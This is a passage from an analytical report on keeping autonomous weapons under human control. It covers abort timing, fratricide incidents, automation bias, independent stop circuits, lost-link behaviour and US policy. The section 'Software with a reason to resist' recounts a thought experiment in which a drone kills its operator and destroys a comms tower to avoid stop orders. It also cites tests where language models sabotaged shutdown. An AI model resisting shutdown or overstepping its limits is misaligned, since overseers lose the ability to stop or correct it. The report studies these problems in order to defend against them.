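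Each extra drone adds five seconds. With ten drones, aborting every attack takes 60.5 seconds, so the process would have to begin more than 4.5 kilometers out. A single command that stops every drone would bring the total back to 15.5 seconds, because the operator makes only one decision. But it would also call off the attacks that were going well, which may make an operator slower to use it.

A better radio would not help much here, because eliminating the link delay would save only 1.5 seconds, while the operator takes 11 seconds to notice and decide. The human delays also vary far more than the mechanical ones. An operator who is talking to someone else and takes 11 seconds just to notice, instead of 6, will be too late to call off the first drone as well. If designers plan around the average operator, many aborts will therefore fail.

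Faster weapons leave even less time to call off an attack. A missile flying at 900 meters a second covers 14 kilometers in 15.5 seconds. Some weapons attack almost as soon as someone releases them. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the example of the CBU-105 bomb in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. The bomb releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks an armored vehicle within seconds. Work calculates that supervising them would take 40 operators, one for each munition.

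Work concludes that a general rule requiring people to be able to deactivate a weapon at any moment is "neither realistic nor desirable", partly because commanders might turn to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. He is right that nobody could supervise the 40 munitions, but his example supports his conclusion because they search a small area for a few seconds, right after a person has chosen a group of targets. It gives much less support for exempting a drone that searches for half an hour, because a lot can change in that time and a person could still call off the attack.

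Work's history includes a weapon of the second kind, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. This American munition could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library of targets. Engineers tested it successfully, but the Pentagon never put it into service because leaders worried it would attack the wrong things, particularly on longer searches over larger areas. A data link would have let an operator step in, but according to CNAS it would also have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

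### Crews that trusted the screen

On March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired to defend themselves.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). FlightGlobal puts the time at just under a minute and the range at 25 kilometers. A minute is nearly four times the 15.5 seconds in the example above, so the crew had time to hold their fire, but they had no reason to doubt what the screen showed.

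The inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide and not just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. The crew believed a missile was coming straight at them, so waiting would have seemed risky, but the inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

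Two checks that could have corrected the computer had failed. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio query to show that they are friendly. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had also never loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous" operation of the battery as a contributing factor, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. According to *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an analysis on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional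 education site, the crew would have been more likely to override the classification by hand if they had seen that picture.

US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. This is consistent with the British findings, because the procedures made it likely that a crew who followed them would accept a wrong answer. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, likewise described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust its software.

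Eleven days after the Tornado's loss, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 over central Iraq, even though more people were involved and communications were better. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command center, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery detected the jet and also took it for a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command center ordered two missiles fired.

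Three matching reports are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Central Command did not explain in its summary what had fooled the operators, but two batteries with the same radar and software could easily share a flaw. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

The US Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, believing the jets were missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed.

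Someone noticed the error quickly. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that at 11:25 p.m. the carrier group's lawyer saw friendly markings on what the Gettysburg had labeled a missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". Yet the group's battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes, compared with the five seconds allowed for a decision in the example above. Both missiles had left the ship by 11:26, so even a prompt order might have come too late. But the delay could have put more lives at risk, because the crew had also targeted a third jet, which they did not fire at.

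The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship's IFF system had been failing repeatedly, and the sailors on watch, like the Patriot crew in 2003, were relying on it without knowing that it had stopped working. The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the mistake partly to a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues did not challenge it firmly enough.

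The second missile seems more likely to have missed through luck and good flying than because it was aborted. In the aircrew's account, which Marine Corps Times and The War Zone relay from the investigation, the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them as they accelerated away. However, The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile "deactivated before impact", and an early Maritime Executive article, *USS Gettysburg nearly shot down a second friendly fighter jet*, said the Navy was looking into whether its guidance had been shut off.

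### Do supervisors overrule machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A person may follow the machine's bad advice, which is called an error of commission, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning, which is called an error of omission. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested the first form in two experiments. Participants saw images and had to tell enemy fighters from civilians, then decide whether to kill. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answers, which they could then change. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information, yet participants reversed their answers in most of the cases where it disagreed. A physically present robot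 had no more influence than one on a screen, though participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

An earlier experiment found a weaker effect. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. None of the participants who got no AI advice chose person C. Among those told that an AI had identified C, 35% chose C, and many explained that an AI does not make mistakes.

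Soldiers may be better than the public at judging when to trust an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. Each person made an initial target identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise the answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. However, the cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and they were answering an online survey rather than making decisions in combat. Kahn and colleagues also say they cannot prove that military training caused the difference.

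None of these experiments quite matches the job of supervising a weapon. Participants had to answer either way, so agreeing with the machine took about as much effort as disagreeing. A supervised weapon continues its attack unless someone stops it, so a supervisor who is distracted, unsure or slow has in effect approved the attack. The experiments therefore probably understate the problem, at least for crews under pressure.

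Making the machine more accurate does not solve this problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A crew that has seen a system be right 500 times has little reason to doubt it the next time. Fewer attacks will go wrong, but the crew will catch a smaller share of the ones that do.

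Teaching crews to distrust the machine would be dangerous too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A second, independent source of information and enough time to look at it would have helped in all of these cases.

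US policy relies heavily on human supervision. The Department of Defense requires senior review of most new autonomous weapons but exempts some that an operator supervises, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. During such attacks, the supervisor has the least time to act and the most reason to trust the screen.

### The gun at Lohatla

Sometimes a weapon fires too quickly for any supervisor to stop it. On October 12, 2007, a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the Lohatla training center. The defense minister, Lekota (2007), told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* that eight guns stood in a row, 20 meters apart, firing at ground targets. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it. When it fired again, it swung all the way to the left and sent a burst along the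 line of guns.

The minister said that the crews at Lohatla had set the guns to manual, with the barrels clamped in position, and that the gun fired one burst of 15 to 20 shots. Yet people often cite Lohatla as a case of a robot weapon firing out of control, and the first reports encouraged this view. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described an officer who tried and failed to stop a "wildly swinging computerised" gun as it fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines.

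The military's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (Semono, 2008) reported that a connection broke between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The same fault had occurred in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

Richard Young, who ran a defense technology company, did not accept that this was the whole explanation. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that he was sure there had been negligence. Young said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the gun's end-stops, physical barriers that keep it from turning outside a set arc. The end-stops would also have cut the gun's electrical and hydraulic power. Both explanations could be true, because a broken pin could have set the gun turning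 and missing end-stops could have let it continue.

Accounts of the burst's length differ too. The minister's statement gives less than a second, Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives an eighth of a second, and Engelbrecht gives eight shells in two seconds. This gun's usual published rate of fire is about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, so 15 to 20 shots would take about two seconds. By any of these figures, the burst was over before a person could have noticed the problem, decided what to do and reached a switch. An emergency stop button would not have saved the first people hit, but a steel barrier might have, because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time.

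### Stopping the software from outside

End-stops also work whatever the gun's computer is doing, whereas an abort command often depends on a computer. If the same computer steers the weapon and processes the order to stop, a fault that makes it steer wrongly may also prevent it from carrying out the order, so the abort is most likely to fail when the crew needs it.

Suppose the main software fails dangerously on one mission in 1,000. If a separate stop circuit also fails one time in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one mission in a million. If the stop function instead runs on the same computer and every dangerous failure disables it too, a failure that can't be stopped happens on one mission in 1,000. A stop function therefore gives little protection if it shares a computer, or even just a battery, with the main software.

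A well-separated stop circuit has its own receiver, its own power supply and a physical switch between the weapon's computer and its warhead or firing mechanism. The computer can send a firing signal, but no current flows unless the switch is closed. Engineers can also add a watchdog timer, a simple circuit that the main computer must reset every fraction of a second. If the computer freezes, the resets stop and the timer cuts the power. The timer does not detect that a normally running computer is attacking the wrong target, so a person still needs a way to open the switch.

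Designers also have to choose what happens when the stop circuit breaks. They can build a gun's switch to open when it loses power, so that a broken wire stops the firing, but on a ship under missile attack this may get the crew killed. On a drone, cutting all power drops the aircraft on whatever is below, so it is usually better to disable the warhead and keep the motor and steering running. If the stop command has a separate radio receiver, that receiver also needs its own authentication.

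### Software with a reason to resist

Some researchers worry that software could have a reason to prevent a stop order, rather than just ignoring one because of a fault. The best known illustration is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but its operator sometimes forbade a strike. The drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it.

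News outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, but it does describe a real design problem. If a system scores points only for destroying targets, obeying a stop order lowers its score. Penalizing one way of avoiding the order leaves all the others open. In tests, some AI language models have sabotaged attempts to shut them down, though those tests did not involve weapons.

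In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed getting around the problem by making the machine uncertain about what people want. An order to stop is then useful information and not just an obstacle. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether it should go ahead. It tries to maximize the value of the result to the human but is uncertain what that value is.

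Suppose a drone's software calculates an 80% chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher and a 20% chance that it is a bus. The commander values destroying a launcher at 10 points and destroying a bus at −20. Attacking at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, and switching off is worth zero. Waiting for a human who always recognizes a bus is worth more, 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, because the attack then goes ahead only against a launcher. More generally, when *U* is the uncertain value of the action and the human always chooses correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, and it is greater than both whenever the software is unsure which is better.

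The argument for waiting is weaker if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e* points in this example, so it beats attacking at once only if the human errs less than a third of the time. If the software is 99% sure that the vehicle is a launcher, attacking at once is worth 9.7 points and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than 2% of the time. A crew that trusts the software too much might approve every attack, and then waiting would be no better than attacking at once.

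The game also assumes that waiting for a human decision has no downside. A drone that waits 15 seconds may lose its target, and that risk weakens the case for having its software defer. The game assumes, too, that the human has a working switch and information that the software lacks, whereas the Patriot crew knew little beyond what their screen showed. Most existing weapons do not weigh human preferences at all. A missile's guidance software, for example, steers toward a target without calculating whether a human would want to stop it.

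For software that calculated the benefit of letting a person check its target, the biggest danger would be misplaced confidence. If it gave a bus only a 1% chance of being a bus, it would calculate almost no benefit from a check. Engineers would still need to include a stop circuit that the software cannot block.

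## What a weapon does when it loses contact

A stop circuit cannot stop a weapon if the order to stop never reaches the circuit. A weapon that loses its link follows instructions that its engineers and crew loaded before launch, so they have to decide what it will do without knowing where it will be or why the link will fail.

### How a weapon detects a lost link

Most ground stations send the weapon a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, often once a second, even when the crew has no orders to give. Each valid heartbeat resets a timer on the weapon. If the timer runs out, the weapon's computer treats the link as lost and starts the programmed response. The PX4 autopilot's timer is set to 10 seconds by default.

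The length of the wait is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and limiting how far the weapon travels without contact. Suppose the station sends one heartbeat a second and the radio loses 20% of them at random. Five in a row will go missing about once an hour, so a five-second timer would raise a false alarm about that often. Ten in a row will go missing about once in 3,400 hours, but a drone flying at 50 meters a second covers half a kilometer in those 10 seconds. Real interference comes in bursts, which makes false alarms more common than in this example.

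Heartbeats need authentication tags as much as orders do. An enemy who could drown out the real signal with forged heartbeats would keep the timer from running out. The weapon would then continue its mission while its crew could not reach it.

A link can fail in only one direction. On May 13, 2009, an American Predator drone supporting the war in Afghanistan lost its return link, which carries data back to the crew. The drone never returned to base, and the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, which investigated, reported that nobody had located a crash site. If only the return link fails, the weapon may still receive heartbeats that keep its timer from running out, even though the crew can't see what it is doing.

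The timer also does not indicate why contact was lost. The enemy may be jamming the link, a hill may be blocking it, a satellite company may have cut its service, or the crew may be dead. Friendly forces can also interrupt the link. In September 2020, an MQ-9A Reaper, a larger armed drone, lost its uplink while rolling down a runway in Kuwait after another American crew tried to launch a drone on the same frequency. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED*, the aircraft swerved left off the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

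### Choosing a response in advance

The table shows the main responses and what can go wrong with each, depending on what is below.

| Response | Over friendly troops | Over civilians | Over enemy ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Troops may mistake it for an enemy drone and shoot | It may carry a live warhead over towns | The enemy can follow it to its launch site |
| Circle and wait | A live warhead stays overhead until fuel runs out | The same, with people who cannot take cover | It is an easy target |
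| Land | Troops must deal with an armed weapon | Someone may pick it up | The enemy captures it intact |
| Continue the attack | Troops may have moved into the target area | Nobody can call it off if a bus arrives | It is most useful here, but the target may be out of date |
| Disarm and fly on | It may still crash into someone | The same, and the explosive remains in the wreck | The enemy gets the explosive and the electronics |
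| Self-destruct | Blast and falling debris | The same | The owner loses the weapon but protects its secrets |

No response is best everywhere, so designers often combine them. A large drone might circle for five minutes in case the link returns, then fly home, or shut down its engine over empty land if it runs low on fuel. A crew can also program different responses for different parts of the route. Those only work if the weapon can determine its position, and an enemy who jams the control link will often jam satellite navigation too.

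A small attack drone has fewer options when it loses contact, because it may carry only enough battery for a one-way trip. If it tries to return to base, it could crash on the way with a live warhead.

Ending a flight automatically when contact is lost can work well, though over a city the crash might kill people. On February 22, 2009, an electrical failure cut all communications with a Predator northeast of Joint Base Balad in Iraq. A preprogrammed routine shut down the engine, and the aircraft crashed without injuring anyone or damaging other property, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009).

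A self-destruct function can also start by mistake. According to a Pentagon test report quoted by UAS Vision, an operator's headset cord hit the space bar aboard the USS Halyburton and started the "self destruct countdown timer" of a Fire Scout, the Navy's unmanned helicopter. Requiring two separate actions to start the countdown would have prevented this.

A weapon can still be dangerous after it shuts down or crashes. A Predator that lost contact in April 2009 came down with a Hellfire missile on board, and a team recovered the wreckage the next day, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B accident report*. Until then, anyone who came across the missile could have taken it or set it off. Another Predator disappeared in September 2017, and the Air Force never found it. Its crew had lost the satellite link about 16 hours into the mission and could not restore it, for "unknown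 reasons", according to Aviation Today's *Lost satellite link caused 2017 MQ-1B mishap, Air Force accident report finds* (2019).

### Two shoot-downs and a stray

On August 2, 2010, a Fire Scout on a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with its operators about 75 minutes after takeoff. It was programmed to return to base, but it flew 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* puts it about 40 miles from the city.

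The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy found a "software anomaly" that had let the helicopter depart from its preprogrammed procedures (FlightGlobal, 2010). It restricted flights and developed a correction. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an "unfortunate user action" contributed. The Navy said its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but flying with a good link does little to test how the helicopter behaves when it loses contact.

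On September 13, 2009, controllers in the United States lost contact with an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and the drone headed for Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, which hit the drone's engine with a Sidewinder missile. The controller then regained the link and steered the Reaper into a remote mountainside, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which relays a New York Times account based on leaked Pentagon documents.

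On that account, stopping this drone took both the missile and a restored link, though people often credit the missile alone. The Air Force's first statement, published by DVIDS (2009), the US military's media service, says only that a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring the drone down. The Air Force reported no civilian injuries.

Russia shot down its own S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth drone, over eastern Ukraine on October 5, 2024. It had been flying with a Russian fighter, reportedly an Su-57. According to Janes, a defense publisher, unnamed Russian officials told news channels that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the fighter's pilot had shot it down for safety. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s stealth drone program suffers major setback due to costly friendly fire* reports that the British Ministry of Defence judged it likely that Russia had lost control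 of the drone and destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. These accounts are compatible, but Russia has published no investigation establishing what failed.

An aviation expert told the BBC that the Su-57 may have been relaying signals from a ground base to extend the drone's range (*Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, 2024). If so, the pilot was flying beside a drone that had stopped responding and was heading deeper into Ukraine.

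The S-70's wreckage fell on ground that Ukrainian forces held, so the missile did not keep the aircraft from Ukraine. The wreckage damaged several houses near the town of Kostiantynivka but hurt nobody, according to a local official cited in Hromadske's *Ukrainian troops shoot down a Russian plane*. The official at first said Ukrainian forces had shot the aircraft down.

Shooting down a weapon may work when every other override has failed, because it doesn't require a code or a working radio on board. But an armed aircraft has to be close enough, and its crew has to know which drone to hit. The Reaper and the S-70 were both large aircraft that their owners could track. An army that launches thousands of small drones a day cannot send a fighter after each one that stops responding.

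### Why jamming favors weapons that need no link

Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, and an attacking drone flies away from its operator and toward the enemy's jammers. If the operator is 10 kilometers away, the jammer is 500 meters away, and both transmit with equal power in all directions, the jammer's signal at the drone is 400 times as strong as the operator's, since (10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400. Directional antennas and frequency hopping can make up some of the difference.

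Trees and hills can also block the signal as a drone descends toward a vehicle, so the operator may lose the picture in the last few seconds even without a jammer.

Many attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operator's skill. Jamming was a major cause, but the estimate also includes failures from other causes, such as technical faults and pilot error.

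Onboard guidance lets a drone finish its attack after it loses the link. The pilot selects a vehicle in the video, and software follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The figures don't come from a controlled trial, so better pilots or easier targets could explain part of the gain. But even half that gain would give armies a strong reason to buy the software.

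AI guidance was still rare in 2024. By Bondar's count, only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine acquired that year had it.

Such a drone is still semi-autonomous, because the pilot chose the target vehicle. But if the link fails 500 meters from the target and the drone is flying at 25 meters a second, nobody can call it off for the last 20 seconds. The abort in the earlier example took 15.5 seconds, so there would have been enough time to stop the drone if the link had worked.

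The software may also lose track of the vehicle behind smoke or trees. It can then abandon the attack, search for the same vehicle, or attack something similar nearby. The last option makes the drone autonomous in practice, and the pressure to allow this grows as jammers reach farther and the link fails earlier in the flight. A drone like Russia's V2U, which reportedly finds its own targets, has no link for a jammer to break.

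Some drones stay connected to their operator through a thin glass fiber that unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies. Video and commands travel along the fiber as light, so a radio jammer can't block them and the enemy can't find the crew by tracking their transmissions. The pilot sees a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. In the winter of 2024–25, Russia used these drones heavily in its Kursk region to attack the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops, and both sides then adopted them widely.

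The cable limits the drone in other ways. Spools in 2025 commonly held 10 to 20 kilometers of fiber. A 10-kilometer spool weighs roughly a kilogram, which a small drone could otherwise use to carry explosives or more battery. The fiber can snag on a tree or break in a sharp turn, and designers still have to decide what the drone should do if that happens. A cable is impractical for ranges of hundreds of kilometers.

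Fiber is therefore the better choice for keeping a person in control, and onboard guidance is better for range and for using drones in large numbers. An army can also combine them, so that the software takes over only if the fiber breaks. But then the drone carries software that can attack without an operator, and a crew could rely on it from the start.

### Expiry as a stop that needs no link

A weapon can be built to destroy itself or stop working after a set time. The most precise international rules on this cover landmines. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. At most 10% of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

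The second limit relies on a backup called self-deactivation. A mine deactivates itself when it permanently uses up a part it needs to work, usually its battery. Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines and 10% fail to self-destruct, leaving 1,000. If the backup fails in 1% of those, 10 mines will still work after 120 days:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Neither mechanism has to be very reliable on its own, so the rule also takes fewer tests to check. To show with 95% confidence that a single mechanism fails less than once in 1,000 times, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. They need only about 30 such tests for a mechanism that may fail 10% of the time, and about 300 for one that may fail 1% of the time.

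As with a weapon's stop circuit, the backup helps this much only if the two failures are independent. If one in ten of the mines that failed to self-destruct had a defect that also disabled the backup, about 1.1% of all the mines would still work, 11 times the limit. A dead battery is a good backup partly because it avoids this problem. If the fuze and the self-destruct mechanism need the same battery, a dead battery may stop the mine from self-destructing, but it also stops anyone from setting it off.

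If a crashed drone's fuze needs electricity and its battery drains within hours, the wreck becomes much less dangerous without anyone having to find it. Bomb disposal teams would still have to deal with the explosive. A battery that drains quickly would matter even more in drones that land beside a road and wait for a vehicle, as some do in Ukraine, because a waiting drone works much like a mine.

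A 30-day limit is far too long for a weapon in flight. A mine stays where it lands, but a drone flying at 50 meters a second can travel 30 kilometers in 10 minutes. If it could fly in any direction, it could reach anything in an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. A two-minute limit would reduce the distance to 6 kilometers and the area to about 113 square kilometers, one twenty-fifth as much.

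A timer also limits the area the drone can reach, even if an enemy is spoofing satellite navigation, because the drone can't go farther than its speed allows. A tailwind of 10 meters a second would add 6 kilometers over 10 minutes. If the timer restarts with each heartbeat signal, the crew has more time while the link works, but forged heartbeats could keep the timer from running out. A timer that starts at launch and never resets avoids that danger, but it would end some attacks the crew still wanted.

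A mine can blow up where it is when its time runs out, but a drone may be over a village, so it is harder to decide what the drone should do. As when a stop circuit breaks, the safest general answer is probably to disable the warhead and keep steering, in this case toward the emptiest place the drone can reach.

The US directive on autonomous weapons includes limits of this kind but no numbers. The 2012 version limited only time, and the Department of Defense added a limit on area in 2023. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the Pentagon now "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography". He is right about the text, but a limit only has to match what the commander intends, so a commander could choose ten minutes or ten hours. The directive also doesn't set a maximum share of weapons that may exceed their limits. A rule modeled on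 the mines protocol could require, for example, that at most 1 in 1,000 drones still be able to attack two minutes after their time limit expires.

### The lost-communications clause

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a missile on a drone. If communications failed or became degraded, the weapon was not to select and attack any target that an authorized human operator had not already selected. A drone whose operator had chosen a particular tank could still attack that tank after losing the link, but it could not look for another. The department's 2017 revision made only administrative changes and kept the rule.

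The clause does not appear in the 2023 text. The corresponding paragraph exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, reads this to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. A drone designed to find new targets after losing contact has such a mode. Senior officials would therefore have to approve it before development and again before it entered service, unless an exemption applied or the deputy secretary of defense waived the review for urgent military need.

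How much the 2023 text changed depends on whether the 2012 version banned weapons that broke this rule or only required senior review for them. The 2012 version said that weapons "must be designed" to follow the rule, which sounds like a ban. But the clause was in a list of weapons that could skip senior review, and the next paragraph let officials approve weapons outside the list. If the 2012 version only required review, the Pentagon could already have approved a drone that searched for new targets after losing contact, and the 2023 text changed little.

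Even so, engineers had a definite test for the old clause, because they could cut the link and see whether the weapon attacked anything new. The 2023 directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It is much harder to tell whether a weapon meets that standard.

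Officials explained the revision only in general terms. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, described "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a Pentagon news article, attributed the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, and said the directive's core was unchanged. An official told Human Rights Watch that the drafters had removed the word "control" from other passages "for technical accuracy", but the lost-communications clause did not contain that word. Scharre's line-by-line commentary, which covers only the changes he considered most significant, does not mention the clause.

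The drafters may have thought the clause redundant, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. But the clause went further than describing what the weapon is meant to do. It required a particular design for when the link fails and operators have the least control.

Another change in 2023 affects weapons that defend bases and ships. The 2012 exemption from senior review covered supervised autonomous weapons located with the people they protected, who could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons at other sites that operators supervise over a network. Breaking Defense concludes that such a weapon may still fire when the network is down and nobody is on site. Firing without contact could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but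 it could kill people if the weapon fires by mistake.

That conclusion is open to question, because the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Its definition of failure includes degraded communications. A weapon that kept firing after its only supervisor lost contact would arguably not meet the definition of operator-supervised, and so would not qualify for the exemption. The directive does not settle the matter, whereas the old clause did for semi-autonomous weapons on drones.

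The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 gave the Pentagon a chance to clarify this. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the same memorandum requires an annual review. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary that month about the risks a rapid rewrite could pose to American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened testing. Lost-link behavior is easy to leave out of a shortened test program because a fault in it does not show while the link is working.

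## Remote diagnostics, software updates and contractor access

When engineers find a fault in how a weapon behaves after losing contact, they have to correct it in every unit already in service. They usually do this through a maintenance connection, which may be a cable in a workshop, Wi-Fi at a base, or a satellite link to the manufacturer. The same connection can let people far from the fighting alter the weapon.

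### What a maintenance connection carries

Health data are small, regular readings such as battery charge, motor temperature and fault codes. Logs are fuller records of the commands the weapon received, the modes it entered and the choices its software made. Sensor recordings take up the most space. Ten minutes of video at 8 megabits a second is 600 megabytes, which would take 80 minutes to send over a radio link running at 1 megabit a second. Crews therefore often copy recordings by cable after a flight. An attack drone that hits its target is destroyed, so its makers can learn only from the data it transmitted on the way.

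Settings, target libraries and software travel to the weapon. A target library is a set of images, radar signatures or other patterns that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. A weapon that uses machine learning may instead have a trained model, which is a large file of numbers. An engineer can't tell from reading the numbers what the weapon will attack. A new library or model can change a weapon's targets even if the rest of its software stays the same.

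A supplier often needs only read access to a weapon's data to find a fault, but a diagnostic channel commonly also gives write access, which allows changes to the weapon. Even a request for a log is a message that the weapon has to receive and act on. Technicians also need to clear old fault codes, recalibrate a compass, or spin a motor to see whether it vibrates. The diagnostic standard for cars, ISO 14229, has commands for reading a sensor, changing a stored value, restarting a computer and loading software, all over one connection. The MAVLink protocol, used by drones, also has messages for both reading and changing settings over one channel.

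Designers can limit which commands each user may send, but this protection depends on the software that enforces it. A data diode gives stronger protection because its hardware passes data only one way. For example, it can have a light source at one end of a glass fiber and a detector at the other, with nothing to send light back. A contractor receiving the data can monitor the weapon but not alter it. The contractor also can't request a log that the weapon didn't send, so designers have to decide in advance which data repairs will need.

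Read access is also risky because logs can show where a unit has been, what it attacked, and under what conditions its drones break off an attack. An enemy who obtained the logs could learn how to make the drones abort without sending them a command.

### How an update reaches the weapon

Suppose engineers learn that a drone sometimes mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher. They retrain the model, and a build computer combines it with the rest of the software into one file, called a release. Testers then try the release in simulation and on a few drones.

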